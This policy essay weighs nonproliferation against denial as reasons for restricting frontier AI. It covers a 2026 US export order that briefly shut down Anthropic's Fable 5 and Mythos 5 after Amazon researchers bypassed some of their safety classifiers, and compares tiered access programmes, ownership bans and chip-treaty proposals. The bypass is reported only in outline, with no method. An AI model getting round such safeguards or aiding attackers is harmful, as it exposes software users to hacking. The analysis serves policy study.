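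Kessler said the government's technical assessments came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers there tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. They could still have considered the remaining risk too high, because even strong safeguards can fail and the model was unusually dangerous.

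### A reported group linked to China

The order may also have been meant to deny Mythos to a rival. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to the model. He relied on one unnamed person and could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how officials had found out. Such a group might also try distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, and this could give China some of Mythos's skill without anyone stealing the weights.

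Anthropic said that it prohibits use of its products from within China, and that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the export controls. This does not settle whether a Chinese group had used the model, since officials might have kept such use secret to protect an intelligence source.

Lutnick's reference to Chinese and Russian military intelligence is only weak evidence that the order was meant to deny capabilities to rivals. He needed a provision that let him act by private letter, and the military-intelligence provision allowed that whatever his main worry was.

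A dispute over Project Glasswing gives better evidence of concern about China. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos. Anthropic then disclosed about 50 additions, Herrera and Nolan report, citing the Washington Post. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's Mythos export controls*, citing Wired, identifies it as SK Telecom, which says there is no basis for linking it with China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic.

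According to the Post, the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's discovery may have settled a dispute that began over the list. Officials could object to the 50 additions because each one added a possible source of misuse or theft, or because the Korean company might have passed its access to China.

The list also helps to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos partners didn't need a way round Fable's classifiers, because Anthropic had already given them a version with fewer safeguards that included the hacking capabilities. If the bypass had been officials' only concern, they could have restricted Fable 5 alone, though they may have covered both products because they share one underlying model.

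### An existing quarrel

Some observers suspected a motive that fits neither rationale. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*). Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

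The quarrel could explain why the government singled out Anthropic and gave it so little time. Officials gave a different reason, that no other model matched Mythos. One official told Axios that any future model at that level would also have to go through the administration. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. So the government's concern extended beyond Anthropic, although bad relations may have made a private settlement harder.

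### Does the order fit either rationale?

As a nonproliferation measure, the order left a large gap because it let Americans keep the capability. Officials' demand before they sent the letter, that Anthropic fix the bypass or take the model down, fits nonproliferation better, because taking the model down would have affected Americans too. The order may therefore have been limited to foreigners only because export law reached no further. It is unclear whether officials expected Anthropic to respond with a complete shutdown, but the shutdown gave them roughly what they had first demanded.

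A takedown would also have served denial by stopping Chinese users who posed as Americans, so the request fits either aim. The terms of Fable 5's return are more informative. The government let the public use the model again worldwide after Anthropic improved a classifier that works the same way on everybody. It did not require Anthropic to verify nationality or allied countries to tighten their security. Officials mainly worried about a rival would have had reason to ask for at least one of these.

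The return of Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. The 26 June exemption depended on a person's employer, and foreign employees of approved organisations could use the model. This is consistent with officials wanting to keep the number of trusted users small. But Anthropic says the organisations approved that day were American, and its international partners were still waiting at the end of the month. Officials may have worried about leaks through foreign partners, or may simply have put Americans first.

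The order added little to Anthropic's own attempt to deny its models to China, since the company had barred use from there before June. The new restrictions mainly affected allies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangers, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them. If Kimi K2.7 can do what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, withholding that ability from China was pointless. The order could still have denied China Fable 5's more advanced hacking skills, but only if someone had found a way past the rest of the model's safeguards.

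On balance, the government's conduct before and after the letter fits nonproliferation better, while the law that Lutnick cited fits denial.

### Was it reasonable to act so quickly?

The government had to decide before anyone knew the extent of the bypass. Anthropic and outside experts, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards, yet Amazon's researchers found a way around some of those safeguards within days of the launch. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. Officials could reasonably fear that more serious techniques would follow, and the AI industry had no agreed standard for judging how serious a bypass was.

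Suppose, using invented figures, that switching the models off for two weeks would cost their users $200 million, and that leaving a serious bypass open for the same period would cause $20 billion of damage. A shutdown would then be worthwhile if the chance of a serious bypass was above 1 per cent ($200 million divided by $20 billion). Officials could therefore have been right to demand a shutdown on 12 June even if the bypass later proved trivial. But this calculation gives no reason to exempt Americans. The last week of the shutdown is also harder to defend than the first night, because tests had by then given officials better evidence about the danger.

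The argument that a government cannot take back a capability after it has spread is weaker for a model that people use over the internet than for published weights. Anthropic withdrew both models within five hours of receiving the letter, which it could not have done if anyone could download them. It could not take back what users had already obtained, such as exploit code or enough answers to help train a copy. A temporary shutdown can therefore prevent some permanent harm, but the government did not face the all-or-nothing choice that publishing the weights would pose.

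Officials told Politico that they had used export controls as a last resort after spending hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic says it had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, then received a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat. The company agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts.

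Several critics were more worried about the precedent than about the two lost weeks. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that developers might tell the government less about their models in future. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler saw an advantage in the precedent, telling the committee that companies that ignored the voluntary arrangements in Trump's executive order of 2 June now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

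His warning holds because large AI developers have foreign staff and customers, and Anthropic, at least, could not separate them from Americans at short notice. Export law therefore gave the government a way to force a model off the American market. But a developer able to verify nationality reliably could obey the same order and still serve Americans, including any criminals.

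## How does each rationale shape the rules on who gets access?

A developer or government can apply seven tests to people who want a restricted model, including nationality. Denying the model to a rival mainly requires knowing which country an applicant belongs to or answers to, while preventing proliferation requires knowing what the applicant will do with the model and how well they will protect their access. In June 2026, Anthropic could have learned from a passport check which of its users were American, but not what they wanted to do with the model.

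| Test | What the supplier checks | Rationale it mainly serves | Mistakes it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | The applicant's citizenship | Denial | Admits an American extortionist, refuses a British hospital engineer |
| Location | Where the applicant connects from | Denial | Admits a Chinese spy who hides his location, refuses an American working in Shanghai |
| Ownership | Who controls the applicant's company | Denial | Admits a front company with an American owner |
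| Identity | Whether applicants are who they claim to be | Both | Admits a criminal with no record |
| Purpose | What the applicant will use the model for | Nonproliferation | Admits a good liar |
| Security | How well the applicant guards the account | Both | Admits a careful person who means harm |
| Monitoring | What the user does once admitted | Nonproliferation | Misses an attack that looks like authorised testing |

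Most of the other tests depend on knowing who the user is. Without that, a supplier cannot check a user's citizenship, and someone it has banned can return under another name. But identity checks reduce privacy. As Techzine pointed out when Anthropic was considering such checks in June, a company may end up storing scans of users' identity documents and measurements of their faces.

Suppliers cannot observe an applicant's purpose directly, so they rely on indirect evidence such as past work and professional certificates. If the customer uses the model through an API, suppliers can monitor that use and correct some of their mistakes.

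### Choosing defenders one by one

Anthropic chose most of the first members of Project Glasswing itself. It named eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered participants free use worth up to $100 million.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more members, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, in over fifteen countries. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of the new members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

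Choosing members by need and security fits nonproliferation. It keeps the number of users small. It also means a foreign water company can qualify while a small American firm with an excellent record does not. A company concerned only with denying the model to China would have no reason to turn the American firm away.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Project Glasswing restricted all of Mythos Preview's abilities because some were dangerous. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic tried to restrict only the dangerous ones. When a Fable user asked about hacking or certain biological topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

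Anthropic did the same with requests that looked like distillation attempts, at first without telling users. AI researchers objected, and two days after the launch Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Blocking distillation can serve either rationale, and it also protects Anthropic from competitors.

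The safeguards seem to hinder ordinary users only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives results for the versions available in November 2026, which also share one underlying model. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

This arrangement suits nonproliferation much better than denial. A Chinese military planner would mostly want Fable's general skill at coding and reasoning, which the safeguards leave intact. To deny that skill to China, Anthropic has to keep Chinese customers off Fable altogether.

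The arrangement prevents proliferation only as well as its safeguards work. A week before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that releasing such capabilities generally would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Amazon's researchers found a bypass soon after the launch, which suggests that this caution was justified.

In August Anthropic gave more defenders limited use of Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Customers can have the model check their code, but they receive only certain outputs, such as a description of a flaw or a patch for it, and a person must approve each fix. The model refuses requests to carry out an attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. A small company can therefore repair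 its software without coming close to holding the capability itself.

### Applying for fewer safeguards

Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for Mythos models at one of three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

- Defense Access is for people who protect systems, for example by analysing malware or confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
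- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to test them. They can have up to 75 approved users, who may develop exploits. Applicants must confirm that they carry out background checks, and must supply evidence such as a testing accreditation or, for an in-house team, published research.
- Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. They can have up to 25 approved users, and Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government".

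In April only about fifty organisations could use a Mythos model. By early December, an independent researcher with a paid subscription could apply for access. This wider access still fits the nonproliferation rationale because Anthropic reserves exploit development for the two higher access levels.

Anthropic also limits what approved customers can pass on. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients, and those clients may not type requests to the model or see its raw answers. This serves the same purpose as a ban on re-exporting a machine. Anthropic normally requires customers to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. From 15 December, even customers at the lowest level must use login methods that resist phishing, which stop thieves from taking over an approved account but don't stop approved customers from using the model for crime.

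Anthropic's published reasons for refusing applicants serve both rationales. In October it said it considered what work an organisation does, whether it could verify the organisation, and the risk that somebody would divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to share access. It also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it made no exception for American ones. That caution is hard to explain as an attempt to deny capabilities to rivals, since a supplier trying to keep America ahead of China would be glad to help the American military. The risk of compelled access is more likely to count against applicants in particular countries, and Anthropic has made that argument about China.

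### OpenAI's trusted defenders

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added higher access levels for people who could give more proof that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Approved companies may use the models only for authorised defensive work by their own staff. They may not sell or share access without permission, or help sanctioned organisations. OpenAI's separate version for government work also forbids offensive operations.

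In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue lets them use the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the automated screening that blocks some security requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is trained to refuse fewer requests and to be better at some kinds of hacking.

OpenAI tested how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with the usual screening and 2 per cent under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Red customers use, completed 95 per cent. Removing the screening made little difference to Sol because OpenAI had trained the model itself to refuse these requests. The important decision is therefore whom to admit to Red. The test measured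 how often the model complied, not whether the resulting attack would have worked.

OpenAI set tighter limits on GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra is the first of its models whose hacking ability it has classed as "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The public version reviews and patches code but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attacker could use a flaw (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026)).

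According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a small group of testers got Astra's advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue. The company warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for an attack.

A developer can profit from its best hacking tools even while restricting access to them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This gives the company a commercial reason to approve defenders who pay, though it also has a safety reason to refuse doubtful ones.

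### Exclusion by ownership

Anthropic did not let customers in China use its models, but Chinese companies got round this through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred organisations controlled from places where Anthropic does not offer its products, wherever they operate. The ban includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in those places. A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called it the first formal, public ban of this kind by a major American AI company.

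The emphasis on control matters when a company has several layers of owners. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore company, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Texas. The Beijing company can choose who runs the Texas firm because it holds a majority at each step, but its share of the firm is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. A supplier that only multiplied the stakes would therefore let the firm in. Anthropic's wording about control should cover this case.

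Anthropic's reasons are mostly about denying AI to rivals. It argued that companies under Chinese control can be legally forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees want. It also feared that these companies would build tools for adversaries' armed forces, or use distillation to improve their own models and compete with American and allied companies. The concern about competition is also commercial, because these companies compete with Anthropic itself.

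The ban on Chinese-owned subsidiaries applies whether a subsidiary wants to design weapons software or get help with its payroll. Chinese ownership is a reasonable warning sign if Chinese officials can demand whatever a subsidiary learns, but a supplier that cared only about nonproliferation could still help with payroll and refuse the weapons work. A supplier trying to deny capabilities to rivals has more reason to exclude both subsidiaries, because it may not be able to tell which one is asking questions to train a rival model.

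The ownership test also misses people. A front company with an American owner would look normal in ownership records. An investor with 40 per cent of a company might be able to pressure its managers without having formal control. A ransomware gang with no Chinese owner also passes the test.

### The government's part

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to powerful models. CyberScoop called the order "scaled-back" and noted that he signed it a few hours after Anthropic announced the larger Project Glasswing. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, writes that developers may voluntarily let the government examine a "covered" model for up to thirty days before release, ahead of any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models are covered.

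The order gives officials time to find dangers and raise objections, but it does not itself forbid anyone to use a model. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot tell which rationale it reflects. A threshold based on what criminals can already do would suggest nonproliferation, while one based on what China can already do would suggest denial.

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as saying that it had told the government who was taking part, and that this was a "short-term step" towards wider release. By August OpenAI was using GPT-5.6 Sol in its regular service. Officials who know the partners' names can object to some of them, though this gives the government less control than choosing the partners itself.

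In July CNBC reported that officials had gone further and were deciding which organisations could use the newest models. The article, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two unnamed people. One said the White House would approve recipients through "Gold Eagle", a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws with private companies.

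A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That may be legally correct even if the unnamed sources are right, because after the June order against Anthropic, a company asked to drop a partner had good reason to agree.

Later documents from Anthropic confirm part of the CNBC report. In August the company was expanding Project Glasswing "alongside US government partners", according to SecurityWeek. In December the government was still helping to review applications for Specialized Access, but Anthropic doesn't mention it doing so for the two lower levels. The public evidence therefore supports a government role in choosing who gets the least restricted models, but not control over every customer's access. Neither the government nor Anthropic has published the criteria that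 officials use, so their choices could serve either rationale.

### Four applicants

Suppose that four applicants want a model like Mythos with few safeguards:

- A German hospital's security team wants to test the hospital's network.
- An American will let an outside firm confirm his citizenship but will not give his name or say what he wants the model for.
- The American subsidiary of a Chinese appliance maker wants to find flaws in the software that runs its refrigerators.
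- A Chinese biosecurity laboratory wants to get better at recognising engineered viruses.

Under a pure nonproliferation rule, the supplier admits an applicant only if the benefit outweighs the danger of adding one more user. A pure denial rule excludes only Chinese applicants and those likely to pass the capability to China.

| Applicant | Pure nonproliferation | Pure denial to China | Anthropic's rules, December 2026 |
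|---|---|---|---|
| German hospital | Yes, with good security and monitoring | Yes, if nothing leaks to China | Can apply for Defense Access |
| Anonymous American | No | Yes | Generally available models only |
| US subsidiary of a Chinese firm | Possibly, on the same terms as other companies | No | No access to any model |
| Chinese biosecurity laboratory | Possibly, on very strict terms | No | No access to any model |

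Both rules lead to the same decision about the hospital, but nonproliferation sets a stricter condition. Suppose that access would prevent $3 million of damage at the hospital each year, and that misuse or theft of its access would cause $1 billion of damage elsewhere. Under nonproliferation, the supplier should admit the hospital only if the yearly chance of misuse or theft is below 0.3 per cent. It could reduce that chance by giving the team patches instead of free use of the model. Under denial, the supplier would worry about theft only if the access might reach China.

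A denial rule requires little of people on the supplier's own side, as the American's case shows. Once the outside firm has confirmed his citizenship, a supplier that wants only to keep the model from China has no reason to ask why he wants it, unless it suspects him of working for Beijing. Under a nonproliferation rule he would not qualify, because the supplier cannot estimate the risk he poses or recognise him if he returns after a ban. Under the June order, he could have used the models without a licence, but the hospital would have needed one.

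If the goal is denial, the refrigerator company is refused access because of its parent. A supplier concerned with nonproliferation would treat the parent as one possible route for a leak and compare that risk with the risks at other manufacturers. It might reasonably give the refrigerator company access if the company had good security and agreed to monitoring. Flaws in internet-connected refrigerators can endanger American homes too.

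The laboratory is the hardest case because biological mistakes can do so much damage. Suppose its work would prevent $30 million of harm a year, but misuse of the model could cause a pandemic costing $1 trillion. The expected harm would exceed the benefit if the yearly chance of misuse were above 0.003 per cent. Few laboratories anywhere could show that they were that safe, so a nonproliferation rule might exclude an American one as well. If a Chinese laboratory could meet that standard, for instance by receiving only the results of a narrow virus-screening tool, the supplier would have no reason to refuse it under nonproliferation but still would under denial, although early detection of an outbreak in China would also protect Americans.

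Anthropic applies the two approaches in sequence. It first excludes applicants by location and ownership, as denial does, and then judges the rest by identity, purpose and security, mostly as nonproliferation does. Because the first step excludes the laboratory and the refrigerator company, Anthropic never examines how trustworthy they are.

### Why defenders might get access first

The argument for letting defenders in early assumes that attackers will eventually get the same capability. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and might release them without adequate safeguards. If that is right, the defenders' head start ends between December 2026 and June 2027. Later attackers cannot use any flaw that defenders fix before then. This head start applies the adaptation buffer that Toner recommends to software.

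In Project Glasswing's first two months, its roughly fifty original partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A patch for widely used software also protects hospitals and small businesses that never had access to the model, provided they install it. That is a good reason to give access first to the people who maintain such software.

But Anthropic says the main constraint is now checking, reporting and patching the flaws its models find. Three security bodies say in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. If patching is the constraint, admitting another hundred organisations that only search for flaws will help less than paying maintainers to repair them. A list of unfixed flaws is also useful to anyone who steals it to plan attacks.

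The Stimson Center argues that efforts to restrict models divert money and attention from building more resilient systems, and leave a few companies and officials with too much power. It cites an estimate that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by only six to nine months, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the government's cybersecurity agency for 2027. These are arguments against relying on restrictions for years, but not against using them to gain a short head start. The Stimson Center accepts that temporary limits on Mythos may have been right.

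Early access for defenders fits the goal of nonproliferation better than the goal of denial. When someone fixes a flaw in Linux, the patch protects Chinese servers as well as American ones. Anyone worried about criminals should welcome that. An official who wants to keep an advantage over China might prefer to leave some flaws unpatched so that American intelligence agencies can use them, although this would leave American systems exposed too.

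### Unpublished criteria and no appeal

Hurel accepts that some models need restricted access. She objects to developers and officials sorting people into access levels without published criteria or any recourse for those they put "on the wrong side of the line". She thinks "trusted partner" can be a political label rather than a technical standard, because neither the term nor the executive order specifies what a partner must do to be trusted.

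She contrasts the order with the European Union's AI Act, which publicly states when the EU's AI Office may request information from a developer or evaluate its model. A developer can read about those powers in advance and argue that officials have exceeded them. Published rules can still be vague, and Hurel notes that the EU's code of practice calls for giving outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term. She also notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it regulates them.

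Officials could reply that if they published the threshold, developers might design models to fall just below it, and adversaries would learn which capabilities worry the United States most. That is a reason to keep some technical details secret, but not to hide how officials decide whether a hospital is trustworthy. Hurel allows for some secrecy too. She wants governments and developers to agree now on minimum disclosures, including what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must show, and write formal standards later. She proposes this order to answer the objection that standards bodies move too slowly.

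Anthropic has since met some of her demands. It publishes the evidence applicants need at each level and several reasons for refusal. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Publishing these details also helps impostors, who can study the requirements and keep applying, but without them honest applicants would not know what to correct.

The lack of recourse remains a problem. A rejected applicant reapplies to the company that refused it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the right to withdraw access at their "sole discretion". Companies can normally choose their customers, and a developer that suspects an attack has to be able to cut someone off at once, but it can still allow an appeal afterwards.

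Appeals matter more as firms come to need access to do business. According to Axios, Anthropic and OpenAI help decide which defenders get the strongest tools, which gives approved security firms an advantage over those refused. A firm turned down for Specialized Access may not know whether Anthropic or the government objected. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects such as Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals, with staff cleared to examine any secret evidence.

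## Can rivals cooperate on nonproliferation while denying each other technology?

On 19 November 2026, the American rule limiting the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect. The same day, President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rivals can evidently discuss shared dangers while one withholds technology from the other. Nonproliferation would also require China to restrain its own AI companies, partly for America's benefit, while America tried to hold those companies back.

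### Sabotage between rivals, nonproliferation for the rest

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, is a plan for rivals to cooperate on nonproliferation while denying each other technology. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the dangers a great power faces if a rival rushes to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to gain a military advantage that nobody might be able to counter, for instance by finding other countries' nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. Either way, the great power has reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

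Hendrycks and his co-authors think a state could sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily. It could covertly degrade a training run, launch a cyberattack on the data centre or, as a last resort, destroy the building with missiles. If every great power knows this, none should dare to try for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

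Threatening a data centre does nothing about a terrorist who downloads a model and runs it on a few rented machines. For "rogue actors" of this kind, the plan relies on nonproliferation by three means:

- Compute security means knowing where high-end chips are, by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building location features into the chips, so that smugglers cannot supply rogue actors.
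- Information security means guarding model weights against theft.
- AI security means safeguards with which developers detect and block malicious use.

China could support these aims and still compete, because the plan also encourages states to use AI in their armies and make chips at home, partly in case a crisis over Taiwan interrupts the supply.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

A state can sabotage only the projects it knows about. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a secret project in time, and that each attack has a 70 per cent chance of ending it. With one attack, the project's overall chance of survival is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44 per cent. With four independent attacks, it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁴, or about 21 per cent. More attacks cannot bring it below 20 per cent, the chance that the rival does not notice the project in time. A government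 that badly wanted dominance might accept those odds.

Supporters of the plan can reply that the largest training runs need data centres too big to hide, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to have some view into one another's. But new algorithms are harder to detect than data centres, and Scher's estimate suggests that developers work out many of the better ones on a handful of chips. The plan's information security also makes monitoring harder, because measures that stop thieves from learning what a company is training can also stop foreign intelligence services. States could reveal the size and location of their data centres while hiding the weights, though this would show little about what goes on inside.

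It is also unclear which projects deserve sabotage. Since every state is supposed to strengthen its economy and army with AI, a Chinese general looking at a new data centre in Texas can't easily tell a bid for dominance from ordinary investment. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states communicate in advance how they would escalate. They admit that setting the thresholds is a "wicked" problem with no purely technical solution.

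Leaders may also lose their nerve. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, to show what fear of a rival can lead a government to consider. The example arguably supports the opposite conclusion, because the United States did not attack and China tested its bomb in 1964. A government might be readier to order a cyberattack, which is less dangerous than an air raid, but it might delay a determined state by only a few months.

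Chip tracking is the hardest part of the plan for rivals to cooperate on. A reliable record of where advanced chips are would help catch smugglers who supply terrorists, but it would also help Washington enforce its controls on China. Beijing has little reason to join while Chinese companies are the buyers Washington most wants to catch. Guarding weights and screening users should be easier to agree on, because neither requires China to reveal how much computing power it has.

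### A treaty that offers chips in return for regulation

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a "Non-Proliferation Treaty" for AI chips, called the Secure Chips Agreement. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Under such regulation, governments would learn of large training runs beforehand, check how developers protect their weights, monitor big data centres and see the results of safety tests. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. To enforce the agreement, suppliers would first give every advanced chip a unique number in a registry. Later measures would include tracking each chip's owners, random audits and features built into the chips.

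Belfield thinks chips are a better target for controls than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. He accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, let developers do without huge clusters.

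Whether this is nonproliferation or denial by a coalition depends on whether China could qualify. Formally it could, because the test is how a state regulates AI. A country that fails this year could pass the necessary laws and buy chips next year, an option CoCom never offered the Soviet Union. But Belfield would build the agreement on the existing export controls, which target China, and the agency could grow out of cooperation among American allies. He also suggests that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, and he puts agreements with adversaries last among that project's steps. If inspectors from allied countries judged Chinese regulation, Beijing would probably regard the certificate as a pretext.

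The exchange also differs from the nuclear one in what states receive. A state that keeps the nuclear treaty gets help with reactors but never a bomb, whereas a state that kept Belfield's agreement would get the same chips that developers use to train the most dangerous models. Everyone else would rely on that state's regulators to prevent harm. His agreement would therefore limit the number of careless holders more than the total number of holders.

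A country that cannot make advanced chips, such as Brazil, would gain a lot from certification. China would gain less because it makes some of its own, and its gain would shrink as its factories improved. It might also want a vote in the agency, or a guarantee that the United States would not cut off the chips over an unrelated dispute.

So far, governments have found it easier to form a coalition than to agree on a treaty. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, as Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. The declaration names no country, but it defines sensitive technologies by the military, intelligence or economic advantage that "hostile actors" would gain from them, which fits the aim of denying technology to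 rivals. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded that countries should not form "exclusive groupings".

### How denial creates suppliers who have to be persuaded

Denying China technology gives it a reason to make its own chips and models, and to sell them to anyone the United States refuses. Trump acknowledged part of this after the Shenzhen meeting, saying that if America doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Once China can export advanced chips in quantity, no agreement to keep them from third countries will work without China's participation.

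Nonproliferation fails if a single supplier defects. Suppose that five suppliers could each provide some dangerous capability, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing all improper buyers for a year. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If resentment of the chip controls lowers one supplier's figure to 50 per cent, the chance that all five refuse falls to 33 per cent. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a government that wants nonproliferation has to consider how its chip controls affect its rival's willingness to cooperate.

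Chip controls may also affect how Chinese companies distribute their models. Serving customers through an API takes a lot of chips, so a company that is short of them can publish the weights instead and let customers provide the hardware. Limits on rented chips therefore give Chinese developers another reason to publish, even though Washington, if it wants to prevent proliferation, has reason to hope they will keep the weights private and sell access. The developers had other reasons to publish, such as winning users abroad, and it is hard to say how much the controls add.

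American announcements can have a similar effect. The hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

The United States and the Soviet Union maintained a nuclear treaty during an embargo, but both already had nuclear weapons by then. China, by contrast, would be accepting limits on who may hold advanced AI while the United States was still trying to keep the best AI from it.

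### Does a lead give the United States leverage?

Supporters of denial can answer that a lead makes an agreement possible, because the country ahead has something to offer and can slow down a little without falling behind. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. If he is right, a bigger lead might convince Beijing to negotiate rather than race.

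The nuclear precedent is discouraging. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the American terms and tested its own bomb in 1949. A country that is behind may prefer to catch up first and negotiate as an equal.

Withholding chips gives Washington leverage only if it would release them in return for something. Suppose Beijing thinks access to American chips is worth $50 billion, and restraining its developers would cost it $30 billion. Beijing would accept that exchange, but Washington would offer it only if it valued Chinese restraint more than the advantage it would lose by selling the chips. An official who wants the largest possible lead will never make the offer, so his restriction will delay China without winning any concession from it.

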